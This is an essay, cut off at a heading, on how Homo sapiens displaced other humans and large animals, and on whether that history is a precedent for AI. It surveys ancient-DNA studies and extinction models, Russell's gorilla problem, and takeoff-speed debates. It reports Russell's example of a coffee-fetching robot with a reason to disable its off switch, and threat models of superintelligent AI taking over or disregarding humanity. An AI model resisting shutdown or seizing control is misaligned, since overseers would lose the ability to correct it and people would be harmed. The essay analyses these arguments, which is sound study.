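# How humans came to dominate other species, and whether it is a precedent for AI

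## How Homo sapiens displaced other humans and large animals

Homo sapiens began as one of several kinds of human. Within the last 70,000 years, it outlasted all the others and came to determine whether most large animals survived. Some people expect artificial intelligence to do the same to humanity. The lessons for AI depend on why Homo sapiens became dominant.

The two main explanations for this displacement are individual intelligence and coordination. Individual intelligence is a person's ability to reason, plan and invent alone. Coordination is people's ability to share knowledge, hand it down and cooperate to use it. It is also possible that neither mattered much, and that Homo sapiens prevailed through luck and greater numbers. The evidence on the Neanderthals leaves this possibility open.

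Modern humans, Homo sapiens, are the only human species left. Archaic humans, such as the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia and the Denisovans of Asia, no longer exist as separate populations. In a lecture reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Claims of pure bloodlines?*, the Harvard geneticist David Reich said at least five human groups were alive 70,000 years ago, and that they differed from one another more than any two peoples living today do.

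### What old DNA can show

Much of this history rests on ancient DNA, which researchers recover from old remains and compare with the DNA of other ancient and living people. They drill powder from a bone or tooth, extract whatever DNA survives and read it in short fragments. Usually, little of it is human. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, screened 34 Neanderthals from Belgium and France, and less than 1 percent of the DNA in the typical sample was human. Some of that was contamination from living people. To exclude it, the team kept only fragments with the damage characteristic of old DNA.

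Researchers can still learn a lot about a population from one good skeleton. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so a single genome effectively samples tens of thousands of ancestors, as Reich told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*).

When separated populations interbreed, which is called admixture, their descendants carry stretches of DNA from both, and the length of those stretches can be used to date the interbreeding. The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human carries whole Neanderthal chromosomes. In every later generation the chromosomes swap parts, which breaks the Neanderthal stretches into shorter ones, so long stretches mean a recent Neanderthal ancestor. Geneticists measure the stretches in centimorgans. One centimorgan is a length with a 1 percent chance of being cut in each generation,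 so after *t* generations the average surviving stretch is about 100/*t* centimorgans long. That is 25 centimorgans after four generations, 1.25 after eighty, and around 0.06 in someone alive today.

Geneticists can detect population replacement, a large change in a region's ancestry, when later inhabitants share no more DNA with the earlier ones than with people from another region. They can't determine the cause from this pattern alone, because a massacre, an epidemic or a slightly lower birth rate among the earlier inhabitants can all produce it.

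### From a few thousand founders to the last Neanderthals

People outside Africa descend mainly from a small founding group. In an earlier interview with Reich, *How one small tribe conquered the world 70,000 years ago*, Patel suggested it had perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people. Reich placed this bottleneck thousands or even tens of thousands of years before the group met Neanderthals. Nobody knows where it happened, though Arabia and the Nile Valley are two guesses. Most African groups of the time probably had equally low genetic diversity, so the founding group was unusual because it spread rather than because it was small.

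Two papers published in December 2024 estimated when modern humans and Neanderthals interbred. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, catalogued the Neanderthal segments in 59 ancient and 275 present-day people and found that nearly all of that DNA came from one extended period of contact between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, sequenced a man who lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago, soon enough after the interbreeding that his Neanderthal segments were still long. Their lengths fitted a single bout of mixing 56 to 98 generations before his group lived. Adding that interval, at 29 years a generation, to his radiocarbon date gives 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. The two estimates used different methods and largely different skeletons,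 and they agree to within a few thousand years.

Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for at least 5,000 years. What remains of them is the one to two percent of Neanderthal DNA in people outside Africa, by the figure in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event*. (Sümer and colleagues put it at two to three.)

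If everyone outside Africa carries DNA from the same episode of interbreeding, then their ancestors still formed one population less than 50,000 years ago. Older modern human bones found outside Africa, in the Levant for instance, must therefore belong to other groups, as Sümer and colleagues point out. Those groups had left Africa earlier but failed to take over, and they seem to have contributed little or no DNA to people today.

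### A forest fire, not a conquest

The early arrivals in Europe did not fare much better. The Ranis people belonged to the same population as a woman whose skull was found at Zlatý kůň in Czechia, 230 kilometres away. She was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them, roughly a second cousin, which suggests that the population was small. Sümer and colleagues estimate that it had a breeding size in the low hundreds. It left no detectable descendants. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* had already reported this for the Zlatý kůň woman alone. Other modern humans of that age, from Siberia and Romania, also contributed little or nothing to later populations. The exception among the early genomes is an individual from Tianyuan in China, whose people were ancestral to East Asians.

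In the earlier interview with Patel, Reich compares this process to a forest fire. The core of the fire is a growing population of modern humans somewhere in the Near East, which throws sparks into Europe, Siberia and South Asia. Each spark is a small group that meets the local archaic humans and mixes with them. Most of these groups die out, as do the Neanderthal and Denisovan groups. After about 39,000 years ago, a later wave from the same core repopulates the land, and most Eurasians get the bulk of their ancestry from it.

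There is good genetic evidence that Homo sapiens interbred with Neanderthals. Of the 13 Eurasian genomes older than 40,000 years, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count four with a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. The evidence that the early groups died out is also fairly strong. The location of the core population is inferred, because there is no comparable series of genomes from the Near East.

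Patel's description of his interview with Reich says that a tribe of 1,000 to 10,000 modern humans "killed off all the other human species 70,000 years ago." The interview itself supports almost none of this. Neanderthals survived for another 30,000 years, and nobody has shown that killing was the main reason the other human species disappeared. The modern humans who lived beside the last Neanderthals in Europe were mostly not the ancestors of later Europeans, whose ancestors arrived after both groups had disappeared from the area. Reich said the process was "not a triumphal march of superiority and inferiority" and that the outcome at the local level was close to random.

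The expansions came only from Africa, and although many failed locally, the African lineage was always the one that survived across Eurasia. A process that was random at every level would not obviously produce that result.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Archaeological evidence has made it harder to defend the traditional explanation that modern humans simply outcompeted other humans for the same game and caves, thanks to better weapons, a wider diet, language or greater intelligence. Archaeologists keep finding these supposed advantages among other humans too. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* lists recent evidence that Neanderthals had flexible diets, complex technology and symbolic behaviour.

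The usual alternative explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is climate change. The last Neanderthals lived through abrupt swings between cold and mild conditions, some within decades, but Neanderthals had already survived whole ice ages during some 400,000 years in Europe and western Asia. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann tested both explanations by simulating Neanderthal and modern human populations as they spread and shrank across a reconstructed Eurasia. In the simulations, climate swings alone did not cause the extinction, and interbreeding contributed little. The Neanderthals died out at a realistic time only when Timmermann made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

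The simulation is decent evidence against climate as the main cause. It is weaker evidence for competition, because the modeller sets the size of the advantage. The simulation shows how big the advantage would have to be but not where it came from, because better tools, larger groups and better brains (for which Reich sees no good genetic evidence) would all enter the equations the same way.

Could the Neanderthals have gone without any such edge? Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, think so. They took birth and death rates from recent hunter-gatherers, gave them to simulated Neanderthals, left modern humans out altogether, and ran populations of 50 to 5,000 people for up to 10,000 years. Three dangers of being few went into the model: inbreeding, random bad years, and the Allee effect, which is a fall in births when people are too thinly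 spread to find mates or helpers. The share of women giving birth in a year was

*E* = *p* × *N* / (*N* + *A*)

where *p* is the normal share, *N* the population and *A* the strength of the effect. Take 1,000 people and a normal interval of three years between births. With *A* at 301, the interval stretches to about four years, and the population died out in every one of ten runs. Four years is an ordinary interval among living foragers. Inbreeding, on the other hand, threatened only groups of about 50, and the lowest estimate for all Neanderthals is 5,000. Inbreeding alone was therefore an unlikely killer.

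Newer DNA evidence supports that last point. Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia were heavily inbred, and skeletal anomalies suggest the same of a family at El Sidrón in Spain. But in late Neanderthals from Belgium and France, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found none of the long identical stretches of DNA that mating between close relatives produces. They also found no significant build-up of harmful mutations from early Neanderthals to late ones, so these populations were not in genetic decline shortly before they vanished. This does not rule out the Allee effect, since a well-connected population can still be sparse.

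The harder question for the small-population view is why Neanderthals died out everywhere within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival, after being few for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that modern humans, just by settling between Neanderthal bands, would have isolated those bands from one another and so worsened every risk of having a small population. That is plausible, but it makes modern humans part of the cause again.

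*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) presents the purest version of the luck hypothesis, in which neither species has any advantage. In the model, Europe holds a fixed number of bands. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its territory, regardless of species. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa. The Neanderthals eventually disappear because migration can bring modern humans back to Europe after they die out there, but nothing can bring back the Neanderthals. The expected wait for this replacement grows with the square of the number of bands, because a newcomer's chance of gaining a foothold is inversely proportional to that number and the time its descendants need to take over is proportional to it.

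Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether this could happen fast enough. Assuming 12,000 years of coexistence, 5,000 people and bands of 50, they could reject pure chance only if a territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years, so the null hypothesis stands for those values. A shorter overlap would make it less plausible, because drift takes time. A bigger weakness is that the main version of the model partly assumes its conclusion, since migrants move only out of Africa. When Kolodny and Feldman let migrants move both ways, the larger population had the better odds, by more than its initial advantage in numbers would suggest. But this does not explain why the African population was larger or why it kept expanding. If its members had learned to get more food from the same land, coordination would indirectly be part of the explanation.

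The absorption hypothesis holds that Neanderthals disappeared mainly by interbreeding with modern humans. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate that small, repeated arrivals of modern humans into Neanderthal communities could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years. If this were the main cause, late Neanderthals should show increasing modern human ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report no recent modern human ancestry in any of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years whose nuclear DNA is available. If mixing had occurred, they expected to find several pieces of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, but the longest candidate measured 0.41. Simulations by Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive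 population expansions in Europe*, also point to strong reproductive isolation between the two groups. Mixed children may have grown up among modern humans, in which case a sample of Neanderthals would miss them. Even so, absorption seems to have been a side effect rather than the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

Violence and imported disease are weaker explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction than their fame suggests. According to the demographic model in *Living on the edge*, Neanderthals lived so far apart that either one would probably have wiped out local groups and then stopped spreading. In the same model, a drop of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children is enough to end the Neanderthals within 2,000 years, and a drop of 0.4 percent is enough to do so in 10,000. Modern humans' advantage could therefore have been too small for anyone alive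 at the time to notice.

A sparse population, a steady inflow of newcomers and a modest advantage in getting food could together explain the evidence, and most researchers treat the hypotheses as compatible. How much the advantage contributed is unsettled. The historian Peter Sahlins warned in October 2026 that theories like these tend to reflect the fears of the society that produces them (Sahlins and Osborne (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*).

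### Denisovans and Homo floresiensis

The evidence that Homo sapiens displaced the other archaic humans is much weaker. Geneticists discovered the Denisovans from DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave, and for years had little more than fragments of them. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues matched proteins and DNA from a massive skull found at Harbin, in north-east China, to the Denisovans, which showed what their faces looked like. The skull is at least 146,000 years old, too old to show how the Denisovans died out. Modern humans did meet them, since people in East Asia and the Pacific carry Denisovan DNA. Their ancestors acquired it after mixing with Neanderthals, so some Denisovans were alive less than 49,000 years ago. The only evidence that Homo sapiens displaced them is that they disappeared, at an unknown date, after this contact.

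Homo floresiensis, a human about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its most recent known bones are about 60,000 years old, and its most recent stone tools about 50,000. The earliest evidence of modern humans at the cave where these were found dates to around 46,000 years ago, so there is no proven overlap. In December 2025 Michael Gagan and colleagues published a rainfall record from a stalagmite on the island. It shows a long drying trend that became severe about 61,000 years ago, as the small elephants that Homo floresiensis hunted were dwindling. Drought is currently a better-documented possible cause of the species' extinction than modern humans.

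### The large animals

The pattern repeats with large animals across continents, which makes coincidence less likely. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024) and found that at least 161 species of large mammal have died out in the last 50,000 years. The heaviest plant-eaters fared worst. Of the 57 species weighing a tonne or more, 11 survive.

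In the 1960s, the American geoscientist Paul Martin named the leading explanation for the extinction of large animals "overkill". He pictured hunters entering the Americas, finding animals with no fear of people, and killing them off in about a thousand years as they advanced south. Sceptics have long doubted that a few people with spears could kill so many animals.

Hunters could drive a slow-breeding species to extinction by killing slightly more animals each year than births could replace. An elephant is pregnant for 22 months and has one calf every four or five years, so even in good conditions a herd grows by only a few percent a year. If births can replace 5 animals in every 100 each year and hunters kill 7, the population shrinks by 2 percent a year. At that rate, 10,000 animals become fewer than 100 in about 230 years, but the loss in any one decade is less than a fifth, which hunters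 could easily attribute to bad luck. Rabbits breed fast enough to withstand the same rate of killing. If this is right, slow breeding should predict extinction better than size does, and in 2002 the ecologist Chris Johnson found that it did. The slow breeders that survived tended to live in trees or deep forest, or to be active at night, which kept them out of hunters' way. A more recent case is New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers exterminated the moa, a group of giant flightless birds. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that these settlers numbered about one person per hundred square kilometres.

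The losses also followed the spread of humans. Australia lost most of its large animals in the millennia after humans arrived there, about 50,000 or more years ago. The Americas lost theirs mainly between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, and Madagascar and New Zealand within the last two thousand years. By a 2004 count from Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, Australia lost 88 percent of its genera of large mammals, South America 83 percent and North America 72 percent. Eurasia lost about a third and Africa about a fifth, and animals there had lived alongside humans longest and had time to learn to avoid them.

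The main objection to blaming humans is that climate change could explain the extinctions. In North America they coincided with abrupt climate changes at the end of the last ice age, and Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that the animals' decline there correlated with temperature but not with human population size. Direct evidence of hunting is also scarce. Donald Grayson and David Meltzer accepted only 14 sites on the continent where early hunters had killed or butchered now-extinct large mammals, all of them mammoths or mastodons. Footprints at White Sands in New Mexico indicate that people were in North America by about 21,000 years ago, long before most of the losses. This early arrival counts against Martin's model of a rapidly advancing front of hunters, but it is consistent with slow attrition over thousands of years, which would also leave few carcasses in any one century.

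One argument against climate as the main cause is that the same animals had survived many earlier swings in and out of ice ages without comparable losses. Islands provide a clearer test because people reached them later. Ground sloths vanished from mainland America around the end of the ice age but lived on in the Caribbean for some 6,000 years more, through the same warming, and disappeared only after people arrived. Climate probably shrank many populations and determined when some losses occurred, especially in northern Eurasia. But it can't easily explain why the losses fell on large, slow-breeding animals, at different dates on different continents. Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any other harm attributed to Homo sapiens in this period.

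## The view that intelligence decided, and the warning about AI drawn from it

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas have a forest to live in. The obvious explanation is that people are more intelligent, which also seems to explain what happened to the mammoths, the moa and perhaps the Neanderthals. If power over other species comes from individual intelligence, anything that reasons much better than humans could take power over humans.

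### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the best-known use of this idea. In 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he wrote that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably be wishing they hadn't. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he named this the gorilla problem. Some ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The argument has five steps:

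1. Humans have power over gorillas.
2. They have it because they are more intelligent.
3. Gorillas have no say in how humans use it.
4. Machines may one day exceed humans in intelligence, as humans exceed gorillas.
5. Humans might then have no more say in their future than gorillas have in theirs.

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute, even where the gorillas have done well. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas fell to about 250 in 1981 and recovered to 604 by 2016. Rangers, vets and money from tourists brought about the recovery, and the gorillas had no more influence over it than over the decline.

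The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Russell mostly assumes rather than argues for. No single person, however clever, could clear a rainforest, and loggers do it with chainsaws, roads and a timber market that none of them invented.

Russell points out that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. To have that reason, the robot needs only a fixed goal and enough intelligence to recognize what might get in the way. It doesn't need to fear death, and Russell does not claim that machines would hate people.

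Russell doesn't claim that machines must beat humans at everything. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, for instance when recalling sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. I think this reply works because it shows that one species can dominate another without outdoing it on every test, although it leaves open which abilities matter.

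The gorilla problem is also not a prediction of doom, because Russell thinks people could build machines that aim to satisfy human values but remain unsure what those values are. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, since it would take the attempt as a sign that it was about to do something the person didn't want.

### Ants and highways

The usual prediction is that if humans did lose control, the machines would be indifferent to them. In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), the physicist Stephen Hawking imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants. But there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, and so "too bad for the ants." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point in an interview filmed for the documentary *iHuman* (2019). He said that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building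 a highway between two cities. He expected that, by default, fully autonomous AI would treat people in much the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to pursue strange goals its makers never intended. Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with more energy and matter, and people live on a planet full of both. The AI might kill everyone by building power plants and computers until the Earth was too hot to live on.

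The history of large animals fits this picture only partly. The hunters who wiped out the moa wanted the birds for food, and were indifferent only to whether the species survived. Sutskever's highway analogy better describes what came later, when farms and roads took land from animals that nobody was hunting.

People do sometimes stop a project to protect another species. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. A year later Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act, and the reservoir filled. The fish survived, partly because biologists had moved some to other rivers. A stronger party can care about a weaker one, but that concern competes with its other goals, and the weaker party cannot enforce it.

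### Pets and livestock

Some animals have done very well out of human dominance, at least in numbers. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 what all the world's mammals weigh:

| Group | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | about 630 |
| Humans | about 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | about 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | about 22 |

Livestock outweigh wild land mammals by almost thirty to one. Pet and stray dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. There are several hundred million dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. Cattle number about 1.5 billion, while the aurochs, the wild ox from which farmers bred them, went extinct when the last one died in Poland in 1627.

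On this evidence, humans might survive superintelligence in large numbers if it found them useful or liked having them around. That is not very reassuring, because farmers decide which cattle breed, what they eat and when they die. Breeders have given commercial turkeys such large breasts that the birds can't mate, so farm workers inseminate them by hand. Pets mostly live better, but their owners still choose when they breed and often which traits they have.

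People also keep animals only as long as they have a reason to. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, it had about 3 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would get even this far. They argue that an AI that wanted workers could build better ones, and an AI that wanted something like pets could design creatures that suited it better. This is plausible if the AI's tastes are as alien as they expect. Their argument would be much weaker if the AI had picked up some real fondness for humans from its training. Even then, it might change humans greatly, since people are fond of dogs and still bred wolves into pugs.

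### Neuron counts and the case for bigger models

One explanation for the intelligence that may have given humans their power is that they simply have more brain. The main evidence comes from the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found a way to count the cells in a whole brain.

Earlier researchers had counted neurons in thin slices and multiplied up, which works badly because neurons are packed much more densely in some regions than in others. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that avoids this problem by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. They grind preserved tissue in detergent, which dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain them, count those in a few small drops under a microscope and multiply by the total volume. A second stain marks a protein found in the nuclei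 of most neurons, which shows what share of the cells are neurons.

In 2009 their team used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons, while textbooks had usually given 100 billion. Only about 16 billion of the 86 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in reasoning and planning. Most of the rest were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

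The human neuron count matters mainly in comparison with other animals. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, compared with only about 11 times as much in primates. By Herculano-Houzel's calculation, a rodent with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. A typical primate brain the size of a human's should have about 93 billion neurons, which is close to the human number, so in this respect the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. She estimates that chimpanzees and gorillas have around 30 billion neurons.

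Supporters of larger AI models saw a parallel with neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, which consist of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. If evolution got from ape to human mostly by adding more of the same parts, developers might get from a weak model to a strong one in the same way. The writer Gwern Branwen used the finding to make this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

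The neuron counts are not enough to support the parallel. They show that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain that size, but not whether the wiring also changed or whether the extra neurons produced the extra ability. The total number of neurons can't be enough to explain that ability, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a person. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, so the number in the cortex may be what matters. But a 2014 study that used a different counting method found 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure.

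In their earlier interview, Patel told Reich that some people in AI believe a model will become intelligent if you just make it bigger. He said they point out that human brains got bigger and humans then took over the Earth. Reich replied that this "doesn't map on in a simple way." A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, whereas computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude in forty years. He was drawn to the idea that humans' special talent is learning from one another, and mentioned studies in which young children and apes solve similar puzzles about equally well.

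The mismatch is as large as Reich suggests. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate it triples in about nine months, and no nine months of AI development have produced anything like the step from chimpanzee to human. Either something other than brain size caused most of that step, or extra brain improves a primate's abilities far more than extra computing improves an AI model's. In both cases, the step from ape to human is a poor guide to how much a given increase in scale will improve AI.

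Brain size may help to explain why humans dominate gorillas, but it can't explain why modern humans outlasted Neanderthals, who also had large brains. Reich told Patel that the two groups' common ancestor probably already had a brain as large as ours.

Today nobody needs brains to find out whether bigger models are better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their error in predicting text. When neither data nor computing power was the limit, they found

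*L* ∝ *N*<sup>−0.076</sup>

where *L* is the error and *N* the number of adjustable connections. A model ten times larger had about 16 percent less error. The improvement was steady across many orders of magnitude, and this is much better evidence for scaling than anything from primate anatomy. It doesn't say how much a 16 percent smaller error is worth in practice.

### Does the step from chimpanzee to human predict a sudden takeoff?

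The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago. For most of that time, our ancestors were not much more powerful than other large animals, and then they spread across the world within a short period. Some people expect AI to follow the same course. The transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI is called takeoff, and people disagree about whether it will be gradual or sudden.

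Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the most careful case for a sudden increase in machine intelligence. He starts from a 1965 suggestion by the mathematician I. J. Good that a machine better than humans at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. Whether this process keeps growing depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls that number *k*, by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, where *k* was the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. In the Chicago reactor of 1942, *k* was just 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists stopped it.

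Nobody could measure *k* for AI in 2013, so Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence. If intelligence got much harder to improve as it rose, each step should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. The fossils show no such slowdown. Evolution took roughly two million years to get from Australopithecus, an ape-like ancestor, to Homo erectus, and somewhat less to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens. The brain also grew only about fourfold by his figure (Reich's was threefold), rather than a hundredfold.

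His argument from energy use is cleverer. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If more thinking were of little use to the animal, the brain should evolve to be smaller, which would save energy. Instead, brains grew for millions of years as their design improved, so the extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

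Yudkowsky then adds that an AI working on its own design would speed up the process that improves it. Natural selection improved brains from outside at a more or less constant rate, and it did not work any better as apes became smarter. If that slow, blind process made steady progress, he argues, a process that gets better as it goes should advance much faster.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, rather than in brain size, which the argument Patel described relies on. He reasons that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so it would have produced humans much sooner if size were all it took. His view fits Reich's objection better than the brain-size argument does, but it also means that people who cite human evolution to argue for sudden takeoff are relying on a different account of it from people who cite it to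 argue for bigger models.

He also considers the objection that humans owe much of their success to language, which lets knowledge build up across generations. If so, part of the leap was a one-time gain that AI can't repeat. He answers that humans may have used only a small part of what communication offers. AIs could copy themselves and pass whole skills to one another, which no human can do. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the original inference, because the leap is weaker evidence about the returns on better brains to the extent that language explains it.

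Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most influential reply in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for producing technology, and that inventing things or passing on knowledge contributed little to their survival and breeding. Much of the benefit of knowledge also goes to the group and to later generations, while selection acts mainly on individuals. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees far better at technology, but selection would not have favored them. When evolution eventually happened to produce some of these changes, technological ability rose sharply.

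AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they should pick up the easy improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Christiano still expected enormous change. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now.

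Yudkowsky has answered that what evolution selected for doesn't matter much here. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an animal with the abilities of a chimpanzee into one that could build nuclear reactors. Small changes in a mind's design can therefore produce huge changes in what it can do, whatever the design was meant to achieve, and AI developers could come across such a change too.

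Yudkowsky has to assume that the leap reflects something about minds in general, so that anyone building them will see similar jumps, while Christiano has to assume that it reflects what evolution happened to select for. Christiano also has to assume that developers will keep finding the simple, powerful improvements soon after they become available, because one that everyone overlooked for years could cause the kind of jump he thinks unlikely.

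In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) doubted both of Christiano's assumptions. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at building up culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Large oversights have happened before, as when researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book in 1969.

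Ngo also suggested why the jump might have come regardless of what evolution was selecting for. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through 1/(1 − *p*) people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 90 percent accuracy that is 10 people, and at 95 percent it is 20. Slightly better memory or slightly more patience could therefore double how long knowledge lasts, and the gains become very steep as accuracy approaches 100 percent. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that his point was only suggestive.

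In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said that Ngo had misread Christiano's reply, whose point was "that evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". Shah argued that even quite poor designers would make smooth progress if they kept judging their systems by what they cared about. I think this is the better reading, and it makes Christiano's position easier to defend. The position still depends on developers being able to measure what they care about. If they train AI on whatever is easiest to score, abilities they weren't tracking could jump, as human technology did.

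*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, objects to comparing AI development with human evolution. Pope argues that evolution starts every bralmost from nothing and that what each brain learns is lost at death, so a sudden leap was bound to follow once humans could pass on their learning. Developers don't restart AI training and discard everything learned at each step, so AI has no similar loss whose end would cause such a leap.

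People can now measure AI's pace directly, so they no longer have to settle this from fossils alone. The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's own help with the research.

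This comes much closer to measuring Yudkowsky's *k* than anything in the fossil record, but it is still rough. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, so the acceleration seems fairly well established, though its size is uncertain.

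A doubling in speed doesn't show that *k* is above one, since each round of help could still add less than the last. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no strong diminishing returns so far. Yudkowsky had claimed the same about human evolution. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would leave little time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expected to come first.

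## The view that accumulated culture and cooperation decided, and what it implies for AI

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, disputes the gorilla problem's premise that humans owe their power to being cleverer than other animals. He thinks a lone human is not nearly clever enough to dominate them. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he collected cases of European explorers stranded in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. Despite their good brains and modern equipment, the explorers commonly starved unless local people helped them.

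One such party set out to cross Australia in 1860 under Robert Burke and William Wills. On the way back they ran short of food at Cooper's Creek, where the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with edible spore cases. After falling out with their hosts, the explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but they kept getting weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha made it safer with methods the explorers didn't know, such as mixing the flour with a lot of water. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

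Camels that escaped from one of these expeditions did fine. Henrich told Patel in *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* that camels can smell distant water and digest plants that would poison a person, while humans have come to rely on culture for much of that work.

These were small, exhausted parties with weeks rather than years to learn, so their deaths show only that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge when time is short. Intelligence still matters for acquiring that knowledge, since a chimpanzee raised by the Yandruwandha would not have learned to make nardoo cakes.

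### Knowing how without knowing why

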